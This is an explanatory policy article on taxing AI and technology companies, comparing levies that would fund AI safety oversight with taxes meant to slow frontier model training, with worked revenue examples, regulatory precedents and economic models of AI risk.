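# Taxing technology companies to fund AI safety or to slow AI development: feasibility and who would pay

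## How taxes reach AI companies, and the two purposes a tax could serve

A tax on artificial intelligence could fall on chips, data centres, electricity, the sales of the companies that build models, or the shares in those companies. Governments already apply ordinary taxes to most of these things. Some people now propose adding a special tax for one of two purposes. The first is to pay for safety work, meaning research, testing, standards and public oversight that reduce serious harm from AI. The second is to slow the training of ever larger models by making it more expensive.

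American politicians have mostly proposed taxing AI for other purposes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) collects proposals from Congress and the states, including a public wealth fund, money for workers and infrastructure, and charges on the electricity that data centres use. Support for a tax on AI is therefore not the same as support for a tax that funds AI safety.

### One paid request and where its money goes

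Suppose an insurance office pays a monthly fee for a program that summarises claims. The program sends the text of a claim to a model such as Anthropic's Claude, which returns a summary. The program's seller pays Anthropic, the model's developer, by the token, a small piece of the text or data that the model processes. Many of Anthropic's customers pay this way, while individuals can also take a fixed monthly subscription, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, a Hindustan Times article on the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

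Anthropic needs compute, the processing power used to train and run models, and rents much of it from cloud providers. These providers, or their landlords, own the data centres, pay the electricity bills and buy the chips from firms such as Nvidia.

A large part of the money an AI developer takes in goes to its suppliers. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, more than half of its operating expenses, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. It will pay one supplier, SpaceX, about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity Anthropic has ordered, according to the prospectus figure reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

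There is a possible tax at every link. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a catalogue from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator that is openly friendly to the idea, sorts the options by who would pay. Laid along the path of the insurance office's money, a selection looks like this:

| Link in the chain | What the money buys | Where a tax could attach |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Chips, for the data centre | Computer equipment; chip imports or exports |
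| Data-centre owner | Space, power and cooling | Property, electricity, water, emissions |
| Cloud provider | Compute, by usage or long contract | Sales of cloud computing; gross receipts |
| Model developer | Tokens or subscriptions | Tokens, AI revenue, windfall profit, shares |
| Application seller | The finished program | Sales of digital goods |
| User | Work that staff might otherwise do | Consumption; automation or layoffs |

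Some companies fill several of the roles in the table. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and together with Microsoft they also sell it compute, resell Claude to their own customers and compete with it, as Hindustan Times noted. Amazon and Google also supply their own chips. A company that does everything in-house makes no sale at links in the chain where its rivals do. If a government taxed rented compute, Anthropic's supplier would charge the tax on the compute used for a Claude request, while Google could answer the same request with its own model in its own data centre without paying the tax. To treat them equally, the government would have to tax all compute used, whether rented or owned, or tax the customer's payment further down the chain.

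The clerk's request also involves only inference, the running of a finished model. The model was trained months earlier, and no customer bought that training as such. A token tax therefore affects training only indirectly, through the income that pays for the next model. Taxing training directly would require measuring it separately from inference, and a cloud bill may not show the difference. CNN Chile reported that Anthropic runs its chips from several suppliers as a single pool and moves capacity to wherever it is most productive.

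### What a tax law has to settle

The tax base is what is taxed, such as the number of tokens a developer sells. The legal taxpayer is the party the law makes liable, which in this example might be Anthropic. A different party may collect the tax. If a customer buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon could add the tax to the bill and send it to the government.

Who ends up poorer once prices, wages and contracts have adjusted is a separate question, called the incidence of the tax. If Anthropic raises its token price by the full amount of the tax, the software seller, the insurance office or the people who buy its policies bear the cost, even though Anthropic sends the money to the government.

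A tax can be per-unit, meaning a fixed sum for each unit, such as 50 cents per million tokens, or ad valorem, meaning a percentage of the price, such as 5% of the token bill. At $10 per million tokens, both come to 50 cents. If the price halves to $5, the per-unit tax is still 50 cents, now a tenth of the price, while the ad valorem tax falls to 25 cents. The difference matters because AI prices fall quickly. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

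A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after Arthur Pigou, who made the case for it in 1920, equals the harm that an activity does to other people. If a training run imposed an expected $50 million of harm on outsiders, the tax on that run would be $50 million, and the developer would go ahead only if it valued the run at more than that. The harm is hard to estimate, however. Faivre and Cen treat catastrophic risk from the most capable models as a harm that developers leave out of their decisions, but they also call its probability and size "inherently speculative". A government that only wants revenue doesn't need an accurate estimate, because it can set the rate well below any plausible harm and still raise money.

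### Why the tax on profit misses the labs

Most countries already have a corporate income tax, which should reach successful AI companies. It applies to profit (revenue minus expenses), and the US federal rate is 21%. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Their 2026 accounts support this for OpenAI, roughly for Anthropic, and less clearly for xAI.

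A profit tax would have raised nothing from OpenAI in 2025 or the first quarter of 2026, because the company lost money in both periods. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss (running costs minus revenue, before interest, tax and most paper revaluations) of $20.92 billion, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. In the first quarter of 2026 it lost another $9.3 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*.

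Anthropic is close to breaking even. It made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, then lost $567 million in the third on revenue of $17 billion, which Nolan attributes mainly to expensive short-term compute. The widely reported net loss of about $104 billion over nine months is a poor measure of the business, because some $94 billion of it arose from a rise in Anthropic's own value, which made its convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) worth more to their holders. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company is already profitable and points to a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. That may well be right as a judgement on the business. But none of these figures is taxable income, which is calculated under separate rules, and an operating loss of $1.26 billion on nine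 months' revenue of $33 billion gives little reason to expect a large tax bill. Tax systems also generally let a company deduct past losses from later profits, and Anthropic's operating loss for 2025 alone was $8.06 billion.

xAI is now part of SpaceX, and here Ramzanali's description needs an amendment. SpaceX's AI division went from an operating loss of $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to a profit of $431 million in the third, according to onvista's *SpaceX schlägt Erwartungen und weist Milliarden-Gewinn aus* (2026). But most of the division's revenue came from renting computing capacity to other developers, as Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, reported. That is a cloud provider's income, and weak evidence that xAI's own model, Grok, makes money.

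Profit taxes collect little partly because of losses and partly because of fast deductions, which matter most for the companies that own the machines. Normally a firm spreads the cost of equipment over the years in which it uses it. A US rule called bonus depreciation lets it deduct much or all of the cost at once. Suppose a firm earns $6 billion before counting the cost of its servers, and buys $10 billion of servers that last five years. If it spreads the cost evenly, it deducts $2 billion, reports a taxable profit of $4 billion and owes $840 million. If it deducts the whole $10 billion in the first year, it reports a loss of $4 billion and owes nothing. This postpones the tax, because the firm has no deduction left for those servers in later years, but a firm that buys more servers every year can keep postponing it for a long time. SpaceX put $16.4 billion into AI equipment and buildings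 in the same quarter in which its AI division earned its $431 million.

The large cloud firms, unlike the labs, are very profitable, yet they pay well under the headline tax rate. Ramzanali cites estimates from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, that put the effective federal rate at 7.9% for Alphabet (Google's parent), 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. He does not say which years the rates cover. By the institute's count, those four and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. These figures cover whole companies, including advertising and online shops, so they are not tax rates on AI. They do show that profit alone would not make an AI company a large taxpayer.

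AI companies can also move profits between countries. An AI developer's most valuable property is intangible: model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), software and know-how. A multinational can place ownership of these assets in a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay that one to use them. The payments reduce profit where the customers are and raise it where the tax is low. Faivre and Cen list this "intangible, mobile" character among the things that make AI harder to tax than physical machines. This matters little for OpenAI today because it has no profits to move, but it would start to matter once its losses ended.

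People who want to raise money from AI companies soon therefore have reason to tax something other than profit, such as revenue. A 5% levy on revenue would have cost Anthropic about $850 million in the third quarter of 2026. If the company had absorbed all of it, its operating loss would have grown from $567 million to about $1.4 billion. Several countries tax revenue through digital services taxes, which apply to what large digital firms earn from local users. It is debatable whether taxing a company that has not yet made a profit is sensible. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI-specific taxes among the risks to its business, Hindustan Times reported.

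### Raising money against slowing things down

The two purposes pull against each other, because a tax raises money only from activity that continues. Imagine a 5% levy on $100 billion of yearly spending on AI services. Assume that sellers add the whole levy to their bills and otherwise leave prices alone. The revenue then depends on how strongly buyers react:

| Response to the levy | Spending that remains, before tax | Revenue |
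|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Spending falls by 10% | $90 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Spending falls by 80% | $20 billion | $1 billion |

If the spending stopped altogether, the levy would raise nothing. Someone who wants the tax to fund safety hopes spending doesn't fall (the top row), while someone who wants it to slow AI development hopes spending does (the lower rows).

The bottom row is somewhat suspect, because a 5% price rise seldom drives away four-fifths of a market unless buyers can get nearly the same thing untaxed. A response of that size would mostly be leakage, meaning activity moving to a place or form the tax does not reach, such as a data centre across the border or a free model on the customer's own computers. The government would then lose the revenue without slowing AI development much.

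The conflict between raising revenue and slowing development also varies with the tax rate. Suppose that taxed spending falls by 2% for each percentage point of tax, which fits the middle row. At a rate t, revenue in billions of dollars is 100 × t × (1 − 2t). Revenue is $4.5 billion at a rate of 5%, peaks at $12.5 billion at 25%, where spending has halved, and returns to zero at 50%. Below the peak, a higher rate both raises more money and discourages more activity. A government gives up revenue for further restraint only above the peak. The 2% figure is invented, and a stronger response would put the peak at a lower rate, but whenever buyers react gradually there is some range of rates over which a higher tax serves both purposes.

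The two purposes still conflict over what to tax. A tax meant to raise revenue should fall on something companies will keep doing, while a tax meant to discourage an activity has to make them do less of it. Faivre and Cen describe three ways a firm can react to a corrective tax: it can do less of the taxed activity, switch to a substitute, or pass the cost to customers. They also record the objection that a firm may simply treat the tax as a fee and carry on. That would be a serious problem if the tax is meant to slow AI down, but close to ideal if it is meant to pay safety researchers every year.

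An agency funded by a deterrent tax would lose income as the tax reduced AI spending. This would be harmless if danger fell in proportion to spending. It might not, if most of the danger came from a few very large training runs while most of the taxed spending went on routine work such as processing insurance claims.

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to do. Supporters of a safety levy would tax AI companies at a modest rate and reserve the money by law for safety work, and would prefer that the tax change little else. Those who want to slow scaling would tie the tax closely to large training runs and set it high enough that frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) delay or shrink those runs. For them, revenue would be a by-product. Opponents of any special tax would leave AI companies under the same rules as everyone else. They argue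 that a separate tax would hold back useful innovation, send work abroad and rest on a definition of AI that nobody can make precise.

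## The case for a levy that pays for safety work

Drug makers pay fees towards the review of their drugs, and many banks pay the agencies that examine them. Supporters of a safety levy say AI companies should likewise pay for the public oversight that their products make necessary. They also complain that the public bodies that test AI models depend on money that legislatures vote each year, which is a small amount and can change with the government.

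Faivre and Cen make two arguments for a levy. California, Colorado and Illinois, among other states, have passed AI laws that depend on government to monitor companies, investigate violations and keep up as the models change, but the laws do not fund this work. Companies can finance their own compliance departments, but no single company will fully fund shared tools such as common tests, audit methods or an incident reporting system. A tax on the sector would give the government a recurring income from the businesses that create the work.

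The government can base the rate of such a levy on the cost of the oversight it funds. Faivre and Cen would keep the rate low enough to avoid distorting the market more than necessary. They suggest charging companies based on an indicator of how much oversight they need, such as the compute they use for frontier training. They think a user fee, which charges regulated firms for the cost of their own regulation, may suit the purpose better than an ordinary tax.

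The principle doesn't determine what share of the cost the companies should pay. Safety work also protects people who never buy an AI product, which is a reason to fund some of it from general taxation. The case for a levy is strongest for testing and supervising particular companies' models, and weaker for basic research that anyone can use.

### What governments spend now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the main public tester of advanced models in the United States. Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research in the 2026 fiscal year, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Faivre and Cen. NIST has asked for $73 million for 2027. *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), shows most of the increase going to CAISI, whose budget would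 rise from $11 million to $28 million.

These are very small sums beside the industry's. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $10 million about every 80 minutes.

The evidence that the money is unstable is more mixed. NIST's total budget rose from $1,157 million in 2025 to $1,847 million in 2026, and the administration then requested $854 million for 2027. Most of the 2026 increase disappears when Gates and Szakal exclude projects that members of Congress direct to particular recipients, and the total then rises only to $1,184 million. The 2027 request is a cut on either measure. So far, CAISI's problem has been a flat budget during the AI boom. It received $10 million in each of three successive years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

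Congress has also not enacted the larger budget for 2027. It had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on October 1, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis cited in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11, and such laws generally continue the previous year's amounts. An agency with its own fee income would be less exposed to these delays if the law let it spend the fees without waiting for Congress.

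CAISI's purpose has changed more than its budget. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, removing "safety" from its name. Officials said the change reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, plans a bill to make CAISI a permanent body with a long-term mission. A levy alone would not achieve this, because more funding does not make it harder for a new administration to redirect an agency.

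Britain spends considerably more. DSIT (2025), the UK's science and technology ministry, allotted the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, enough to maintain its current operations. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the Budget included the money. The announcement doesn't specify a period, but if the £120 million is spread over the three financial years from 2027/28, the institute would have about £100 million a year in total, or $130 million at $1.30 to the pound. Britain funds the institute without a levy on AI companies, which shows that general taxation can pay for an agency of this size when a government wants one.

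World spending on safety work is harder to estimate, because AI companies do not usually report safety research separately. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that spending should be over a thousand times higher. If the target is 1% of US GDP, about $310 billion a year, that implies current spending of less than $310 million a year. This is a rough ceiling derived from the post's headline claim, and it may leave out much of what the labs spend internally. The 1% target comes from the economics of valuing lives.

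### Jones's estimate of what safety is worth

Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, asks in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* how much a society should pay to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. Jones deliberately leaves future generations out of the main calculation, so the answer depends only on what people alive today would pay to protect themselves.

The calculation starts with the value that US agencies use when they write safety rules, about $10 million for each death prevented. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). This is a one-off sum, however, because the $10 million covers all of a person's remaining years. If the danger arrives in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones estimates that people could pay roughly 5–10% of income each year to avoid it.

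That would be the right amount only if the money removed the whole risk. To allow for spending that works less well, Jones builds a model of one typical person who divides income between consumption and safety. More safety spending lowers the chance of extinction, which can happen once, at the end of a period of several years. The person should keep adding to safety until the last dollar buys as much value in extra survival as it would have bought in consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three numbers:

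safety spending ÷ consumption = response of risk to spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life

Average consumption is $56,000 a year, so a remaining life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones cautiously guesses a response of 0.01, meaning that a 1% rise in safety spending cuts the risk by 0.01%. With a 1% risk, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so safety spending should be about 1.8% of consumption.

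The full model replaces the guess with a curve relating spending to risk. In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn ones. The risk varied from 0 to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Giving some weight to future people raised the average to 18.4%. In an interview with Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026)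 put 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year and quoted Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The recommendation in the main case looks too high on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person at today's income and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The likely cause is that the formula appears to measure the value of life in years of income but the spending in ten-year periods. With both in years, the main case justifies no spending. Spending one year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and remove a quarter of the 1% risk, which is worth $25,000.

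The broader argument can still hold, but it depends on a larger risk. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, removing a quarter of the risk would be worth $125,000 per person, and spending several per cent of GDP a year would again make sense. People disagree about whether 5% is reasonable. Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, recalls that quite a few people at the conference where Jones presented the paper thought AI had a good chance of killing everyone, and they tended to come from Silicon Valley.

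The value placed on a life is also open to challenge. A commenter on the forum post notes that charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less than the American figure. That difference should matter to someone deciding where to donate, but it matters less for a levy, because a government that decides against the levy is unlikely to collect the money anyway and spend it on health in poor countries.

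A modest levy needs a much weaker case than Jones's. There are about 340 million Americans, and valuing each life at $10 million gives a total of $3.4 quadrillion. Spending $100 million a year would be worthwhile if each year's money lowered the chance of everyone dying by about 1 in 34 million. No one could measure a change that small, and the same reasoning could justify funding agencies that work on pandemics or nuclear weapons. Still, someone who thinks the risk from AI is far below 1% could support an agency of this size.

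Jones ends the paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, and use the revenue to fund safety research. The paper proposes no rate and does not model the tax. Jones raises the question because the labs' decisions impose large risks on others. In the interview with Gilson, Jones compared the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab keeps racing because slowing down alone would not remove the danger from its rivals.

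### What a levy would raise

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to $68 billion over a year, and OpenAI's first-quarter revenue of $5.7 billion to about $23 billion. Together they make a tax base of roughly $91 billion. That leaves out every other developer and uses an old figure for OpenAI. On the other hand, it counts worldwide sales, of which any one government might reach only a part. Assuming the levy doesn't reduce sales, it would raise:

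| Rate | Yearly yield | Multiple of CAISI's $10 million | Share of Jones's $310 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $91 million | 9 | 0.03% |
| 1% | $910 million | 91 | 0.3% |
| 3% | $2.7 billion | 273 | 0.9% |

The lowest rate would raise nearly $100 million a year, the amount Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need, according to FedScoop. Anthropic would owe about $68 million a year, less than it will pay SpaceX each day once all the compute it has ordered is running.

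No plausible levy rate would raise close to Jones's $310 billion. Even all of the two companies' revenue would cover less than a third of it. A 3% levy would need a tax base of more than $10 trillion, a third of the US economy, to raise the full amount. A government that believed Jones's figure would have to use general taxes or borrowing, as it does for defence. Supporters of a levy on AI companies have a stronger case when they argue from the cost of an oversight agency.

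### Levies that already fund oversight

The closest existing model is the fee the European Union charges under its Digital Services Act, a law on illegal content and other risks on online platforms. Each year the European Commission estimates the cost of supervising the largest platforms and search engines and divides it among them by number of users. The estimate for 2023 was about €45 million. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income.

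Under that cap, a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta complained that profitable companies had to make up the difference. Meta and TikTok sued the Commission, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their fees for 2023, on the procedural ground that the Commission had set out its method of calculation in the wrong kind of legal act. The court kept the fees in force for up to a year so that the Commission could correct this. An AI levy with the same cap would have charged OpenAI nothing for 2025, when it made a loss.

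Britain avoids the problem by basing its fee on revenue. Under the Online Safety Act, large online services pay for the work of Ofcom, the communications regulator, from 2026/27. The fee applies to companies with at least £250 million of worldwide revenue from the regulated services, unless less than £10 million of it comes from the UK. Ofcom expected a rate of about 0.02–0.03%, which costs the companies very little. On the $91 billion base above, that rate would raise $18–27 million a year, close to the $28 million requested for CAISI.

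Faivre and Cen cite American tobacco fees as a precedent. Tobacco companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) $712 million a year to regulate their products, an amount Congress set in law. The FDA divides the total among types of product, and then among companies by market share. The funding is dependable, but the formula's list of products is out of date. It omits e-cigarettes, so their makers pay no fee even though regulating them has become a large part of the FDA's work. An AI levy that listed "chatbots" or "language models" could go out of date much faster.

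Washington State has a surcharge on large computing firms that funds higher education and job training. It applies to corporate groups with more than $25 billion of worldwide revenue, including Microsoft and Amazon. In 2026 the rate rose from 1.22% to 7.5% of certain income taxed in the state, and the annual cap per group rose from $9 million to $75 million. A group reaches the new cap at $1 billion of taxable income and pays no surcharge on income above that. The cap makes the surcharge useless for discouraging growth, but this is not a drawback for a levy meant only to raise money.

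All four cases show that governments can identify a small group of large technology or tobacco companies and make them pay. The disputes have mostly been over how to calculate the payments. An AI levy would probably work best if it charged companies based on revenue, as Ofcom does, and based the total on the cost of the work, as the European Commission does.

### Would the money improve safety?

Even if the companies pay the levy, the legislature may cut the funding it already provides. If a levy gave CAISI $91 million a year and Congress responded by cancelling its existing $10 million, the gain would be $81 million. California had a dispute of this kind after its voters raised tobacco taxes in 2016 through Proposition 56, which Faivre and Cen cite as an example of reserving revenue for public programmes. Much of the money was for the state's health programme for people on low incomes. Doctors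 and dentists had expected higher payments, but the governor proposed using the money to cover the programme's ordinary growth in costs.

The danger to CAISI is limited because Congress can't withdraw more than it now gives. If Congress cancelled all $55 million of NIST's AI research money, a 0.1% levy would still leave NIST $36 million better off. Britain has more to lose, since its institute already receives a substantial budget from general taxation. A law could require the government to maintain its existing contribution, but a later legislature could repeal it. Faivre and Cen point out that revenue the law doesn't reserve may never be spent on oversight, though leaving it unreserved lets governments respond to changing needs.

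An agency may also go easy on the companies that fund it. If its income rises with AI revenue, it gains when the industry grows, and a decision to hold back a dangerous product would cut its budget. The companies would also lobby over the levy's design. Faivre and Cen expect well-resourced AI firms to press for exemptions and narrow definitions, and cite evidence that companies that lobby more pay lower effective tax rates.

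Setting the total by the cost of the work, as the European Commission does, removes the first problem because the agency's budget no longer depends on sales. The lobbying would remain, but a compulsory fee probably gives companies less influence than voluntary help, which governments already accept. According to HM Treasury, Britain is spending £100 million on a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The laboratory doesn't regulate either company, but if a safety tester relied on gifts of that size, a company could threaten to withdraw them, which it can't do with a tax.

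Public money does not guarantee independence either. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the administration was hostile to Burns's former employer, Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer also notes that neither the government nor the labs are legally required to act on CAISI's findings. A levy would pay for more tests, but Congress would have to pass a separate law to require anyone to act on the results.

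Safety work may also be unable to use much more money quickly. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI struggles to hire people who could earn far more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. A 0.1% levy would multiply CAISI's budget by nine. A 1% levy would raise $910 million a year, more than the $844 million Congress gave all of NIST's laboratory programmes for 2026. An agency that had to spend that much within a year or two would probably waste a good part of it. Obernolte offered an amendment to give CAISI $100 million a year and then withdrew it, saying no one could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

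Extra money would help with some of this, because it could pay for higher salaries and the compute that large tests require. The government could also start with a low rate, put unspent revenue in a reserve and give grants to universities. These measures make a levy of 0.1% look workable within a few years, but they are less convincing at 1% or more, where the government would need many more research groups than it could fund well at first. Some people would rather use tax credits to encourage companies to do safety research themselves.

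### Where current proposals would send the money

None of the main American proposals to tax AI reserves money for safety work, judging by the descriptions in Faivre and Cen and in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren would spend the revenue on health care, jobs and education. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, would use a tax on commercial AI to fund apprenticeships, and Senator Ron Wyden is interested in a programme to protect the wages of workers who lose their jobs to AI. Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI Horizon Fund would support workers, infrastructure and environmental measures. Representative Greg Casar's token tax is also about jobs.

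The industry's support for taxation is mostly about inequality as well. According to Roll Call, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that the extreme inequality AI may cause would justify a stronger tax policy. It is unclear from this whether he would back a safety levy. A legislator could add one to any of these proposals by reserving a small share of the revenue for safety work. For example, 1% of a tax that raised $10 billion would provide $100 million a year.

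The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for AI taxes in general. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A budget procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax laws by a simple majority, which Faivre and Cen count as an advantage of taxation over other kinds of AI regulation. President Trump could still veto such a law, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

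Giving CAISI money has more support than taxing companies to provide it. A House committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, which would make CAISI permanent and provide $20 million a year, according to FedScoop. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the withdrawn amendment for $100 million, and Kratsios has said that CAISI could benefit from more resources. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before new members take office in January 2027.

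## The case for a tax that slows risky scaling

A company that trains a more capable model keeps much of the financial gain. If the model contributes to a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over AI, the harm falls on everyone, including people who never used it. Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality, and they expect companies to do too much of whatever causes it. Supporters of a tax to slow AI therefore conclude that labs build powerful models too soon. Faivre and Cen add that the risk does some harm even if the catastrophe never happens, because people fear it and society has to respond to that fear.

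Suppose a training run adds 0.01 percentage points (one chance in 10,000) to the probability that everyone dies. A developer worth $1 trillion would lose all its value if that happened, so the added risk costs its shareholders an expected $100 million. If they expect to earn $5 billion from the run, going ahead looks like an easy decision. The shareholders would die too, but their lives are a tiny share of the lives the run puts at risk.

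Competition makes this worse. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs that race through the most dangerous stretch of AI development. A catastrophe would destroy all three businesses, but each lab cares only about its own, so it counts a third of the danger its speed creates. In the main scenario, the labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would stretch the race to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are not predictions.

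Gan attributes 65% of the difference in risk to competition for commercial leadership and the rest to the externality. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the share due to competition falls to 44%. But the model includes only the labs' own losses, and adding the public's losses would make the externality far larger.

### Why supporters prefer a price to a ban

A government could forbid dangerous training runs instead of taxing them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research until development can proceed safely. The two countries don't trust each other, so the plan depends on verification.

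A tax is easier to adjust, because the government can start with a low rate and raise it if the evidence of danger grows. Companies decide for themselves which training runs are worth the tax, so officials don't have to judge the merits of each one. Officials also don't have to agree on what makes a model safe enough to train, which is hard when experts disagree about what the danger is.

A short ban may also gain little useful time. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, creating an "overhang" that makes capabilities jump when the pause ends. A tax partly reduces this overhang because labs become willing to pay more to keep scaling as AI becomes more valuable. But this also means the tax slows them less over time unless the government keeps raising the rate.

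Governments also have the institutions to collect a tax. Faivre and Cen point out that tax authorities already have auditors and records on many AI firms, and that the firms have accountants. A new licensing agency would first have to hire experts and write standards. This advantage is greater for a tax on revenue, which companies already report, than for a tax on training compute, which they don't normally report on tax returns.

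In the United States, a tax is also easier to pass than a ban, because it can go through budget reconciliation. Most other bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats, with 56 seats, could not ban large training runs without Republican votes. However, reconciliation excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to another purpose. A tax that raised billions of dollars would probably qualify. A tax so high that nobody paid it would be easier to challenge, so reconciliation is least suited to taxes that come closest to a ban.

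### What the proposals would charge

Two participants in an AI governance hackathon put forward a "data tax" on the Effective Altruism Forum. It depends on the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and the amount of data used to train it:

charge = rate × parameters × bytes of data − exemption, with a minimum of zero

The rate varies with the type of data. A company that continues training an existing model pays the difference between the charge on the finished model and the charge on the original. Without that rule, it could split a large run into many small ones and claim the exemption each time.

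As an illustration, they set the exemption to zero and chose a rate that would put a $1 billion tax on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. That is about 200 times the cost of its training run. They put GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text. At the same rate, the tax would be 73 cents on a small model that detects skin cancer in photographs, and $100 billion on a model with ten times GPT-3's parameters and ten times its data.

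The compute needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by the data it processes, so the data tax is close to a tax on training compute. But the amount owed depends heavily on what counts as data. The 45 terabytes were raw web text, which OpenAI filtered down to about 570 gigabytes. The tax on the filtered text would be about $13 million.

Another option in the proposal is a charge that rises more steeply with model size, which would spare small models almost entirely. But if someone found a way to get the same capability from half the parameters, a steep enough curve could reduce a prohibitive charge of $1 trillion to almost nothing. The simple formula would reduce it only to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive.

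One commenter on the forum thought the proposal followed carbon taxes too closely. Taxing each driver's fuel makes sense because a thousand drivers do about a thousand times as much harm as one. With AI, the commenter argued, the first company to reach a new level of capability adds a lot of risk, more than those that later match it. The commenter suggested taxing only models above some fraction of the size of the largest existing one, such as 30%, in proportion to the excess. If the largest model had 10 trillion parameters, a company would pay tax on 7 trillion parameters for a new model of the same size and nothing for a model with 3 trillion.

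Most of the industry would not pay this frontier-only charge. It would make being first less rewarding, which matters if competition for the lead drives much of the race. It would do little about dangers that grow as more companies acquire powerful models, such as misuse. The commenter also doubted that a tax was the right tool, because taxes are useful when there are too many polluters to supervise individually, and perhaps five companies, at most 20, could meaningfully advance the frontier. An international body could require each of them to ask permission before doing so.

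Another option is to tax training compute above a threshold. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and recommends against using it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. A moderate tax leaves that decision to the company, but a prohibitive one would block training runs on the basis of compute alone.

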